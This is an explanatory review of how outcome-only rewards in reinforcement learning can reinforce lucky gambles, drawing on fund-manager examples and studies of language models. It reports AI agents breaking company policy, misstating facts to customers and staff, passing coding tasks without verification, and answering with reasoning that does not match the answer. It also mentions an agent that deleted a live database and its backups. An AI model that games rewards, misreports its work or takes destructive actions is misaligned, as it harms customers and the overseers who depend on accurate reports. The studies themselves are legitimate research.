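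In another of their examples, even the expected total is misleading. An agent repeatedly bets all its money on a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Its expected wealth grows by 5% a round, but one win and one loss leave it with only 90% of what it had. If it starts with 100, its expected wealth after 100 rounds is about 13,000, while an agent that gets 50 heads and 50 tails ends with about 0.5. A few extremely lucky agents account for the high expectation. Betting only a quarter of its money each round would maximize the agent's long-run growth rate, with typical growth of about 0.6% a round. Baumann and colleagues review three methods that help agents learn such cautious strategies, but researchers have tested these methods only in fairly simple environments.

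### Simulating disasters and putting a price on them

Developers can use a simulator to make disasters more common instead of waiting for them to happen by chance. If the simulator raises the probability of a disaster from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, then 10,000 gambles will include about 100 disasters. Developers can keep the average update correct by giving each disaster a thousandth of its usual weight and slightly raising the weight of the other results.

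Companies already use simulators this way for self-driving cars. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator that can generate events almost impossible to record in large numbers on real roads, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. In tests of OpenDriveLab's *World Engine*, extra training on simulated dangerous scenes improved driving without making it worse in common situations.

Developers can also search for disastrous failures. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict which starting conditions would cause failures, using data from earlier, less reliable versions of the agent. The search found a fall by the humanoid in about 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing, and a crash by a simulated car in 198 times fewer. The method works only if the final agent fails in similar ways to the earlier versions.

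Once disasters appear in training, the reward has to include a suitable penalty for them. If the penalty is fixed, the result depends on a weight that developers choose by hand, as *SafeDojo* (2026) notes. *SafeDojo* instead sets a limit on safety violations and adjusts the penalty during training based on how far the policy exceeds that limit.

GRPO's division makes the penalty harder to set. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that if developers combine rewards and penalties before dividing, changing the penalty for one kind of violation also changes the influence of the rewards and the other penalties. Both methods therefore divide rewards and safety penalties by their own spreads before combining them. This separation doesn't by itself make the penalty large enough. If the risky action in the GRPO example always earned 0.6 for the task and disasters were counted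 separately, the penalty's multiplier would have to exceed about 67 before the average update discouraged the gamble. An automatic adjustment could reach that value, but only if training includes enough disasters and the limit on disasters is lower than the rate at which gambling causes them.

These remedies require developers to foresee what could go wrong and estimate how often it would happen and how much harm it would do. If the real chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000 and developers assume 1 in 100,000, their corrected average will count only a tenth of the expected loss. Waymo's simulator can create situations its cars have never encountered, which reduces the need for past examples, but its engineers still specify scenes through text prompts and road layouts.

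To penalize an accident like the PocketOS deletion during training, developers would have needed a simulated company where the agent could reach both the live database and its backups. The attempt would have had to run long enough for the damage to appear, and the reward would have had to count the losses of the rental businesses that depended on the data.

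## Fund managers rewarded for bets that happened to win

Investors who choose fund managers by their past returns are also rewarding outcomes, and luck alone can produce an impressive record. Suppose 1,000 managers have no skill and each has an even chance of beating a benchmark in any year. About 31 will beat it five years running, since 1,000 divided by 2<sup>5</sup> is 31.25. The chance that at least one beats it ten years running is 62%.

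The highest returns go mainly to managers who take the most risk. Suppose 500 cautious managers and 500 bold ones both average 8% a year. Within each group, returns follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 5 percentage points for the cautious managers and 20 for the bold ones. In a typical year, about 27 managers earn more than 40%. Practically all of them are bold, because a cautious manager would need a result more than six standard deviations above average. About 27 other bold managers lose more than 24%.

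The top of the ranking would look much the same even if boldness were a bad gamble. If the bold managers averaged only 4%, about 18 of them would still earn more than 40%. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a similar result for firms, from a 1991 model by the organization theorist James March. With enough competitors, the firm with the most variable results is likely to come first, whatever its average.

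### How closures imitate skill

Funds that do badly often close, and some databases then drop them. In the example, both groups of funds average 8%. Suppose each fund closes after any year in which it loses more than 10%. About 92 bold funds close in the first year, and almost no cautious ones do. The remaining bold funds average 14.5%, compared with 8.0% for the cautious ones, so boldness seems to raise returns.

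Fund closures can also make past returns seem to predict future ones. The table includes only funds that survived the first year, grouped by their return in that year.

| First-year return | Second-year average, surviving funds only | Second-year average, all funds |
|---|---|---|
| −10% to 0% | 12.6% | 8% |
| 0% to 20% | 9.6% | 8% |
| Above 20% | 14.3% | 8% |

Nearly all the funds in the top group are bold, and a bold fund survives the second year only if it avoids a large loss. The earlier winners therefore seem to win again, although no manager has any skill. Brown and colleagues (1992) analyzed this effect in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, when other researchers had recently reported that past mutual fund performance predicts future performance. Their numerical examples show that the effect can be strong enough to account for that evidence.

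If skill explained the results, the second-year average should rise steadily from the bottom group to the top. In the example, the bottom group does better than the middle one because the surviving funds with poor first years are also mostly bold. *J shape of performance persistence*, a follow-up to the work of Brown and colleagues, sorts funds into more than two groups because comparing only winners with losers would hide this pattern.

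Fund companies commonly give new funds seed money to build a record, and typically open a fund to the public only if its returns are attractive. Databases then include the successful funds' early returns but leave out the abandoned trials. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) calls the resulting error incubation bias.

The same problem affects studies of how to run a company. Denrell studied risky strategies, which tend to end very well or very badly (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2004). Because data on the failures then disappear, a practice that only makes results more variable can look like a cause of success. Denrell adds that people call the same behavior visionary when it works and reckless when it fails.

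### How much skill is left

Fama and French estimated how much of the variation in returns among 3,156 actively managed US stock mutual funds from 1984 to 2006 came from luck. A fund's *alpha* is its average return minus that of a mix of passive investments with similar characteristics. They divided each fund's estimated alpha by its standard error to get a *t-statistic*, which is large when a good record would be hard to explain by chance.

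They then simulated a world without differences in skill by subtracting each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns, so that its true alpha was zero. They drew 273 months at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated every t-statistic from those months. They repeated this 10,000 times to see what t-statistics luck alone would produce.

| Position among funds | Simulated, no alpha | Actual, after costs | Actual, before costs |
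|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 50th percentile | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After costs, even the fund at the 95th percentile did slightly worse than would be expected by chance if every manager had just enough skill to cover costs. Before costs, the best funds did better than expected by chance and the worst did worse, so managers do differ in skill, but the differences are small. The simulations suggest that fewer than 16% of managers add more than 1.25 percentage points a year before expenses.

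An investor can't easily identify skilled managers, because bad managers who were lucky are also among the top performers. According to Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance*, Fama and French expect the top 3% of active funds to perform only about as well as a portfolio of cheap index funds.

Harvey and Liu (2022) argue in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns* that this method is too likely to miss skill. Because the simulation draws months from the whole period, a fund with 23 months of data can have as few as 11 in a simulated sample. Short samples produce extreme t-statistics by chance, which makes real funds' successes look unexceptional. When they corrected this, their results fell between those of Fama and French and those of a 2006 study that found many skilled managers.

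Skill is hard to distinguish from luck partly because there is too little data. Suppose a skilled manager adds 1.25 percentage points a year to a fund's return, and luck moves that return by about 5 points in a typical year. It would take 64 years of results before the estimate of the manager's contribution was likely to reach twice its margin of error.

### Selling protection against rare disasters

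A manager can also deliberately produce a good record by taking a risk that rarely causes a loss. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) gives the example of an invented manager, Oz, who starts a fund with $100 million. Oz sells about 111 contracts, each of which pays the buyer $1 million if an event with a 10% chance, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market, happens within the year. At a fair price of $100,000 each, the contracts bring in about $11 million, which Oz invests along with the original $100 million in Treasury bills that pay 4%.

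Nine times in ten, the event doesn't happen and the fund grows by 15.5%. Otherwise the fund pays out $111 million, leaving investors with about $4.5 million. The average return before fees is about 4.4%, roughly what investors would get from Treasury bills without Oz.

Oz charges a typical hedge fund fee, 2% of the assets each year plus 20% of any return above the benchmark. Foster and Young calculate that Oz can expect to earn more than $19 million in five years. The fund has a 59% chance of not crashing in that time, in which case nobody discovers the trick.

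They also prove that an unskilled manager can imitate any record of excess returns. Suppose the manager has an amount *w* and wants to multiply it by *x* relative to the benchmark this year. The manager sells contracts that each pay 1 with probability 1 − 1/*x*, at a fair price. The money from the sales, added to *w*, is enough to cover *xw* contracts. With probability 1/*x* the manager owes nothing and keeps *xw*; otherwise the fund loses everything. Its average value is still *w*. If the manager repeats this for *T* years, the chance of producing the whole record is

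$$\frac{1}{x_1 x_2 \cdots x_T}.$$

Modest records are therefore easy to fake. A manager who tries to fake one has a 62% chance of beating the benchmark by 10% every year for five years, and a 46% chance of beating it by 4% every year for 20 years.

This is why common fee schemes can't screen out imitators. A scheme that pays a skilled manager for a record must pay the same fee to an imitator who produces that record by luck. The imitator earns the fee less often, but the fund's average return is lower by the same factor. Foster and Young prove that, if managers never pay a penalty, an imitator's expected fee is at least as large a share of the fund's expected value as a skilled manager's.

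The imitation doesn't require dishonesty. Foster and Young note that unskilled managers who sincerely believe they can beat the market produce the same bad outcomes for investors as con artists do. One real strategy that resembles Oz's is to sell insurance against a fall of more than about 7% in the US stock market over the next few months. Foster and Young cite evidence that many hedge funds have returns like those from selling such insurance, though this doesn't prove that their managers intended it.

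In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, the economist Raghuram Rajan (2005) raised the same concern about the financial system as a whole. According to the IMF's (2015) outline of his argument, managers' pay rises strongly with good performance and falls only mildly with bad performance. Such pay encourages *tail risks*, which carry a small chance of severe losses but let a manager appear to outperform most of the time. Rajan warned that banks and other intermediaries were exposed to these risks.

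### When a spectacular success suggests poor judgment

An unusually good result can even be evidence of poor judgment, as Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue about forecasters in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010). Extreme events are rare, so forecasters who use all the available information seldom predict one. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that forecasters who overreact to signals predict them more often, and so get more of the credit when a prediction happens to come true.

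Suppose that 80 forecasters are careful and 20 are rash, and that a crash happens in one period out of 20. The rash forecasters predict a crash half the time, at random, so one in 20 of their crash predictions is right. The careful forecasters each predict a crash once in 100 periods, and half of those predictions are right. Over many periods, the rash forecasters make 56% of the correct crash predictions, although they are only a fifth of the group. They also give 19 false alarms for every correct prediction, compared with one for the careful forecasters.

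Denrell and Fang tested the idea with two laboratory experiments and with economists' forecasts in *The Wall Street Journal*. According to RealClearMarkets' *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), they used predictions by roughly 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* reports that the forecasters with big wins against the consensus were the worst over the long term. Scoring all the forecasts, instead of only the memorable ones, would have shown this.

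Denrell and Liu extended the argument in 2012 to fields where early success leads to more success. In their model, people differ less in merit than in how strongly word of mouth and similar forces amplify their early luck, so the very top performers are mostly those whose luck is amplified most. Liu and Tsay illustrate the argument with 8,297 acts in the US music charts from 1980 to 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 placed their next single between 40th and 45th on average. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the highest predicted position for their next single.

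### Paying for luck

Baron and Hershey's physician story, described earlier, shows that people judge a decision partly by its result. Employers also pay for results that an employee couldn't control. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) found that chief executives' pay responds to luck, such as oil price changes that raise or lower an oil company's profits. Gauriot and Page (2019) compared footballers' shots that went in off the post with similar shots that didn't score. The scorers received better ratings, and the lucky goals influenced their managers' decisions.

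Rewarding results can still be reasonable when nothing better is available. Liu and Tsay note that successful people may be more able than others as well as luckier, so copying them can work. But results are a poor guide to ability when they depend mostly on luck. An executive doesn't control the world oil price, and a football shot that goes in off the post is hardly better than one that hits the post and bounces out.

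Hedge fund fees show how much it can cost to reward wins without penalizing losses. If an investor gains $20 million in one fund and loses $20 million in another, they have made nothing but still owe the first fund $4 million at the usual 20% rate. Ben-David, Birru and Rossi (2020), in *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, studied nearly 6,000 funds from 1995 to 2016, whose contracts set an average incentive fee of 19.0% of profits. Because losses offset so little of the fees, investors paid $113.3 billion on total profits of $228.2 billion, or 49.6%. In 2008 the funds lost $147.1 billion before fees and still collected $4.4 billion in incentive fees.

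Most funds had a *high-water mark*, a rule that a fund must recover an investor's earlier losses before charging that investor another incentive fee. Losses reduce later fees under this rule only if the fund stays open and the investor stays in it. Managers often close funds after large losses, and investors often withdraw their money, so the credit for those losses goes unused. Ben-David and colleagues attribute 13.8 percentage points of the effective fee to these closures and withdrawals, and about 15 more to the fact that losses in one fund don't reduce the fees charged by another. Funds below their high-water mark also tend to take more risk than funds that have reached it.

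### Deferred pay and clawbacks

Investors can hold back a manager's bonus for several years, or take it back if the fund later loses money, which is called a *clawback*. Either gives hidden risks more time to appear, but the gamble would still attract Oz, because buying only Treasury bills would never earn a bonus. If Oz's investors held back every bonus for five years and canceled them all after a crash, Oz would still have a 59% chance of collecting. With contracts that pay out in only one year in 100, the chance would be 95%, although the excess returns and the bonuses would be much smaller.

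In *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), Foster and Young show that postponed bonuses and clawbacks don't eliminate this kind of gaming unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategies. No payment scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone. In an earlier abstract, Foster and Young say that imitators can still gain substantially even when investors impose outright penalties for poor performance.

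A penalty as large as the bonus would remove most of Oz's incentive. In the first year, the incentive fee is worth about $2.1 million on average. If Oz also had to pay 20% of any shortfall, a crash would cost about $19.9 million, and the average incentive fee would fall to about $0.1 million. But few managers could pay such a penalty, and Oz would still collect the 2% management fee. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* proposes a different class of contracts intended to remove the incentive to fake skill, which is an easier goal than identifying which managers have skill.

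The evidence that longer pay periods reduce risk-taking is mostly indirect. *Are fund managers incentivised to ignore stock market jumps* shows, in a theoretical model, that bonuses can lead managers to disregard the risk of a crash, especially if they expect to stay for only a few years. Ma, Tang and Gómez (2016), in *Portfolio Manager Compensation and Mutual Fund Performance*, found that funds did better when their managers' pay depended explicitly on performance, particularly when it was measured over a longer period. That result concerns returns rather than hidden risk, and better-run companies may be more likely to choose longer periods. Experience with high-water marks suggests that delayed penalties are much less effective when a manager can close the fund and leave.

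### Where the comparison with training holds

A market selects among managers who each have one track record. Policy-gradient training updates a single policy using many attempts, including the failed ones, so it can detect differences that would be almost impossible to detect in fund returns. In the deployment example, testing first succeeded 95% of the time and skipping the tests succeeded 70% of the time. With 100 attempts of each kind, that gap would be about five times its standard error.

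*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows why repeated attempts matter. It simulates 50 firms, each equally likely to have high skill (1) or low skill (0). A firm's performance is its skill plus luck, and new firms replace the worst 10% in each period. When luck came from a distribution with many extreme values and each firm kept its first draw for life, the share of skilled firms rose at first and then fell back to nearly half. The share kept rising when each firm drew new luck every period.

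When a firm's luck is fixed, it needs an extreme score to survive for long, and extreme scores come mostly from extreme luck. In the simulation, about two-thirds of new firms scoring above 1 are skilled, but only 53% of those scoring above 10 are. When luck is redrawn each period, a firm has to pass many separate tests, and skill helps with all of them. Training on fresh attempts resembles the case with redrawn luck. Training a policy on a fixed log to reach a requested return is closer to the case with fixed luck, because the lucky attempts in the log remain lucky however often training reuses them.

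Even filtered imitation differs from the fund market, because it depends on how many funds of each kind pass the filter, not on their average returns. In the example with closures, the number of bold funds falls from 500 to 408 after one year, while the number of cautious funds barely changes. An investor who compares the survivors' average returns would conclude that bold funds do better. A policy that copied the survivors in proportion to their numbers would become slightly more cautious. If it copied only the funds that earned more than 40%, it would become entirely bold.

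| Training method | Resemblance to the fund market |
|---|---|
| Policy gradient on fresh attempts | Weak, because failures count against the gamble |
| Copying all attempts that pass a fair pass-or-fail check | Partial, because failures disappear but frequent failure still leaves fewer examples to copy |
| Copying only the highest graded scores, or training for the best of several attempts | Strong, because variable actions produce most of the top scores |
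| Requesting a high return from a fixed log | Strong when outcomes depend on chance |
| Any method whose reward omits or caps a disaster | Strong, because the gamble can keep a good record like Oz's |

Developers also act like fund investors when they train several models and release the one with the best test score. Suppose 20 models each have a true success rate of 70%, and developers test each one on a separate random set of 100 tasks. The highest score will be about 78% on average. Developers can test the winner on new tasks within hours, whereas an investor must wait years for comparable evidence.

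More attempts give little protection against risks like Oz's if the disaster is too rare to appear in training, and none if the disaster doesn't affect the reward. Training can reward a policy for taking such a risk even if the policy has no understanding of it, just as an unskilled manager can sincerely mistake a hidden gamble for talent.

Developers have stronger remedies than investors. Scoring an attempt after a delay works like deferred pay, and subtracting later losses works like a clawback. A policy has no personal wealth to limit the penalty and can't escape it by closing a fund, although a floor on the reward or GRPO's division by the spread of rewards can create a similar limit. Developers also have the transparency that Foster and Young recommend, since the trajectory shows whether an agent ran the tests before it deployed, but an outcome reward doesn't use that information.

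## How often language models succeed by luck, and whether training removes it

Several groups have graded the trajectories of language models' successful attempts, which an outcome reward ignores. They found flaws in under 1% to 78% of these attempts, depending on the study. The range is wide partly because the groups counted different kinds of flaws: correct answers with faulty reasoning, working code from a disorderly process, and completed tasks in which the agent broke a rule.

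Only some of these successes are lucky. A success depends heavily on luck if the same behavior would often have failed. The most direct test would be to repeat the behavior many times, because grading a single attempt gives only indirect evidence.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined three language models' correct answers to mathematics problems. They used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to check each solution for invalid steps. It found at least one in 20% to 40% of the correct attempts, depending on which model wrote them.

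A solution counts toward the 20% to 40% figure if it has even one invalid step, so the figure includes slips that didn't affect the result as well as guessed answers. Ding and colleagues also found that many AI judges are too strict, objecting to trivial faults such as unsimplified fractions. The share of lucky guesses may therefore be well below 20% to 40%.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. It looked for correct solutions that used a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or searching for the answer numerically, instead of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. Shortcuts produced between 8.2% and 44.1% of each model's correct answers, including 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 11.0% for Kimi-K3. They were more common on harder problems, rising from 2.2% on ordinary problems to 28.3% on olympiad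 problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

Not every shortcut is a gamble. One problem asked for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the number's sixth root, then tested nearby primes until six of them gave the right product. This avoids the number theory that the problem was meant to test, but it works reliably, and multiplying the primes proves the answer. Another model came much closer to gambling when it wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing a candidate.

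Models can avoid some of these bets. On a hard set of mathematics problems, Ren and colleagues discouraged shortcuts in the prompt and let the model abstain if it had no valid derivation. Abstentions rose from none to 27.3% of problems. Correct answers reached by shortcuts fell from 9.4% of problems to 2.1%, while correct answers with acceptable reasoning fell only from 41.2% to 35.2%. Under ordinary scoring, a wrong guess scores no worse than a blank, so guessing is the better policy whenever the model has no solution.

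These rates depend on an automatic judge that agreed with human experts about 75% of the time. The judge caught only 61% of the shortcuts the experts had identified, so Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds. But the same figures imply that the experts had accepted about a third of the solutions the judge flagged, and these false positives partly offset the shortcuts it missed.

### Working code from a disorderly process

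The "Lucky Passes" described earlier are coding runs that passed but scored below 47 out of 100 for orderly work. To calculate the score, Sahoo and colleagues merge several passing runs of the same task into a map of known solutions, leaving out the run they are scoring. Software labels each action as exploring, editing, verifying or bookkeeping. A run can earn up to 25 points for covering the map, 25 for moving forward without backtracking or blind retries, and 40 for how closely its actions and stages of work match the map. Every passing run gets the remaining 10.

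That cut-off comes from a pilot study, where it was the point on a related score that best separated passing runs from failing ones. A Lucky Pass is therefore roughly a passing run that resembles failing ones. Such a run may have passed by luck, but the resemblance is only loosely connected with luck, since the related score ranks a passing run above a failing one only 77% of the time.

The rate of Lucky Passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Many of these runs were wasteful rather than risky. In one, GPT-4.1 fixed the fault and passed the relevant tests by step 43, then spent 57 more steps rereading the same directories. Another run counted as a pass even though it never edited the faulty source code, which suggests a problem with the tests or the log.

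Fifty-seven of the 122 Lucky Passes included no verification. Among them are the 19 short runs mentioned earlier, 17 of which came from Claude Opus 4.6. Six of those 17 solved the same task. If an untested fix to that task nearly always works, skipping the tests was hardly a gamble. Checking this would require counting the untested fixes that failed as well as those that passed.

The overall rate also depends on the maps. It falls from 10.7% to 9.4% without the 15 runs that took a valid but unusual route, and it was 8.3% when Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the maps without runs from the model being scored.

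### Completed tasks that broke a rule

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, studied agents that serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop in the τ-bench benchmark. They call a success "corrupt" if the agent completed the task but broke company policy, misstated the policy or the data, claimed to have done something it hadn't, ignored the customer's wishes or left a question unanswered. GPT-5 acted as the judge. The table shows success rates before and after removing the corrupt successes.

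| Model | Shop, all successes | Shop, no violations | Airline, all successes | Airline, no violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Corrupt successes made up between 27% and 78% of all successes. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline cases that the judge had flagged and confirmed 30 of the 32 from GPT-5 and 94 of the 99 from the other two models. The judge therefore raised few false alarms, but this check can't show how many violations the judge missed.

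In one case, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account, which listed a regular membership, but still described the customer as Gold in its note to the human staff. It received full reward because it had checked the account and left the database unchanged. In another case, Kimi-K2-Thinking told a customer that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m.

Most of these violations involve no gamble over the reward. The false note, for example, would earn full reward every time, so training would have no failures to learn from. These violations are closer to the earlier example of corrupted bookings, where the reward left out the harm. Whether harm follows can still depend on chance, as when an agent skips an identity check and the customer may or may not be an impostor.

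A few successes did depend on luck. In one, the customer agreed to buy a new ticket, but the simulator ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 never made the booking. It received full reward because the benchmark's correct outcome was no change to the database. If it had made the booking, which the airline's rules allowed, it would have scored zero.

### Why training should favor sound reasoning

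Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that outcome rewards improve reasoning even though they never check it. Let α be the chance that an attempt with sound reasoning reaches the right answer, and β the chance for an attempt with flawed reasoning. If a fraction *p* of attempts are sound, GRPO's average advantages in large groups are

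$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{flawed: } -\frac{p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, training makes sound reasoning more likely. This is the earlier result about average updates, with ways of reasoning in place of actions.

How strong the effect is depends on how often flawed reasoning succeeds. In the invented examples below, a model reasons soundly half the time and guesses at random the other half. The last column shows how strongly, on average, plain policy-gradient training pushes the model toward or away from guessing.

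| Type of question | Sound reasoning succeeds | Guess succeeds | Guesses among correct answers | Push on guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 60% | 0.1% | 0.2% | −0.150 |
| Four options | 60% | 25% | 29% | −0.088 |
| Four options, harder | 20% | 25% | 56% | +0.013 |

In the last row, training favors guessing because guessing works better. Wen and colleagues acknowledge exceptions like this, noting that outcome rewards can reinforce a model's biases if those biases happen to lead to right answers.

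Their experiments mostly support the argument. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that other researchers had trained on outcome rewards. A smaller model judged each solution's reasoning several times. On pass@*k*, the original model caught up as *k* grew. When they required sound reasoning as well as a right answer, the trained model stayed ahead for every *k* up to 1,024 on the AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 competition problems. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on a third, which included many physics problems.

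Wen and colleagues also repeated the training to see when the change occurred. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps onward, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial fraction of its answers still contained flawed reasoning.

GRPO can do little to remove those remaining flaws. With a 99% success rate and 16 attempts per group, every attempt succeeds in about 85% of groups, and those groups produce no update. At that success rate, flawed reasoning is hardly a gamble on the training questions, but it may fail on new ones.

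### Training runs in which the flaws persisted

Ding and colleagues found less improvement when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems. The model's accuracy rose, but the share of its correct attempts that had flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%, so these attempts grew in number about as fast as correct attempts with sound reasoning.

This may be compatible with the results of Wen and colleagues, because the questions a model can answer change during training. Ding and colleagues grouped questions by success rate and found that correct answers most often had flawed reasoning when the model rarely answered the question correctly. Suppose a model first gives 400 correct answers, all to easy questions, and 30% have flawed reasoning. Later it gives 700 correct answers to easy questions, 20% of them with flawed reasoning, and 300 to hard questions, 50% of them with flawed reasoning.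 The overall share with flawed reasoning only falls from 30% to 29%, although the model's reasoning on easy questions has improved. The two studies also used different models and judges.

Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images and found that its reasoning became less reliable during training. A judge checked whether the model's written reasoning supported its final answer. In one example, the model's reasoning led to −11, but it answered 10, which was correct and earned full reward.

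Accuracy rose from 51% to 54% during training, but the share of all answers that didn't match their reasoning also rose, from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. The share of questions answered correctly with matching reasoning peaked at 51.2% after 20 to 30 steps, then fell to 47.4%. About 3.5% of the original model's correct answers didn't match their reasoning, compared with 12% of the trained model's. A smaller, 3-billion-parameter model showed the same trend.

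An answer that is inconsistent with the model's written reasoning may still be reliable rather than a guess. The model may have recognized the answer from the image and then written reasoning that played no part in choosing it.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use the reasoning they write. The researchers trained a small model on 40 kinds of task, cut its reasoning short at different points and measured how much its answer changed. After training, the answer depended less on the reasoning in 19 of the 40 tasks, and in 17 a second model was less able to infer the answer from the reasoning alone. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without writing any reasoning did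 about as well or better.

These results suggest why outcome rewards improved reasoning in one study and not in another. Wen and colleagues' argument assumes that sound reasoning makes a right answer more likely. This is usually true of competition problems, because they take several steps to solve and a random guess rarely works. If a model can answer a question without its written reasoning, α and β are about equal, and on average the reward doesn't favor sound reasoning over unsound reasoning. If the reasoning started out consistent, random changes would then mostly make it less consistent. This could explain the decline that Jia and colleagues found, although their experiment didn't test the cause.

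### Training that also checks the reasoning

If outcome rewards don't remove flawed successes, developers can reward them less. In a first trial, Ding and colleagues treated them as failures. The model improved more slowly at first than with ordinary outcome rewards, but eventually scored higher on AIME 2024. They concluded that flawed successes help early in training, when the model can produce few sound solutions to learn from, but hinder learning later if they get the same reward as sound ones.

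Their method, FAPO, therefore treats flawed successes differently as the model improves. Sound successes score 1, flawed successes 0 and wrong answers −1. In a group with two sound successes, two flawed ones and four wrong answers, the average is −0.25. Flawed successes score above the average, so training reinforces them. With four sound, two flawed and two wrong, the average is +0.25, and training discourages the flawed successes. This happens whenever sound successes outnumber wrong answers. Compared with outcome rewards alone, FAPO reduced the share of flawed successes and raised accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks and one general science benchmark.

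Jia and colleagues compared three ways of adding a check on reasoning to the outcome reward.

| Reward | Correct | Correct, with consistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Outcome plus a score for each step | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| Outcome plus a score for the whole solution | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Outcome plus a ranking of the correct solutions | 55.9% | 54.7% |

The ranking worked best, while scoring each step did slightly worse than using no check. Yu and colleagues also added rewards for their two measures, which made reasoning more informative without reducing accuracy.

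Some of these gains may come from what the judge teaches the model rather than from removing luck. A judge that identifies invalid steps provides information that an outcome reward lacks, and in the first trial by Ding and colleagues, the judge was much larger than the model it helped to train.

Sahoo and colleagues propose a more direct comparison for coding agents as future work. Developers would train two copies of the same model on equal numbers of passing runs, one set selected at random and the other by the score for orderly work, and test both on new tasks. That score penalizes wasteful retries as well as missing tests, so a study of gambling would also need to compare runs that differ only in whether the agent tested its fix.

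## Whether trained models become readier to gamble

Finding lucky or flawed successes in the training data doesn't show what a model learns from them. The most direct test would be to train a model on outcome rewards alone, in tasks whose odds the researchers had set, and then compare how the original and trained versions handle risky choices unlike any in those tasks.

To isolate the effect of luck, the researchers could train two groups of model copies on the same tasks, where each task offers a safe action and a gamble. One group would receive the actual outcome as its reward. The other would receive the average reward for the chosen action, whether a gamble won or lost. If the first group ended up taking more risks than the second, luck would be the likely cause. Without the second group, a change in risk-taking might only mean that training had taught the model to calculate odds differently.

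According to the earlier arithmetic, plain policy-gradient training gives both groups the same average update, so any difference between them would have to come from luck early in training. A high cut-off, or GRPO's division step applied to graded scores, could make the groups diverge.

The new choices would need some pairs with equal averages, to detect a preference for variance, and others with unequal averages, to detect bad gambles. The researchers would also have to ask the model for the averages, because a model that miscalculates can take a bad gamble by mistake. They would need many runs too. If the share of risky choices varies by about 10 percentage points between runs, 20 runs in each group would measure the difference to within about 6 points.

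Researchers could test whether training makes models readier to gamble using models such as Olmo 3, an open language model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) used Olmo 3 to test whether training had made the model more inclined to please its grader. It did not find this effect, which Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported elsewhere, so a test of gambling would also need more than one model.

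### Puzzles with known odds

The closest study is the puzzle experiment by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, in which a key usually opens a chest but only a hammer works if the lock has changed. They wrote every game their small models learned from, so they knew the best choice at each point.

Let ν be the chance, before the first try, that the lock has changed. A key fails by bad luck 20% of the time on an unchanged lock and always fails on a changed one. After *k* failures, the chance that the lock has changed is therefore

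$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}.$$

If the next try is the last, the hammer wins with probability π(*k*) and the key wins with probability 0.8 × (1 − π(*k*)). The hammer is therefore the better choice once π(*k*) exceeds about 0.44. The table compares these probabilities with the average choices of 18 models.

| Situation | Key wins | Hammer wins | Hammer's share before training | Hammer's share after |
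|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock changes 5% of the time, one failure | 63% | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| Lock changes 5% of the time, two failures | 35% | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| Lock changes 30% of the time, one failure | 25% | 68% | 67% | 84% |

Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer about as often as the lock had changed, because the player in their training games did the same. Outcome rewards then moved each choice toward the tool more likely to win.

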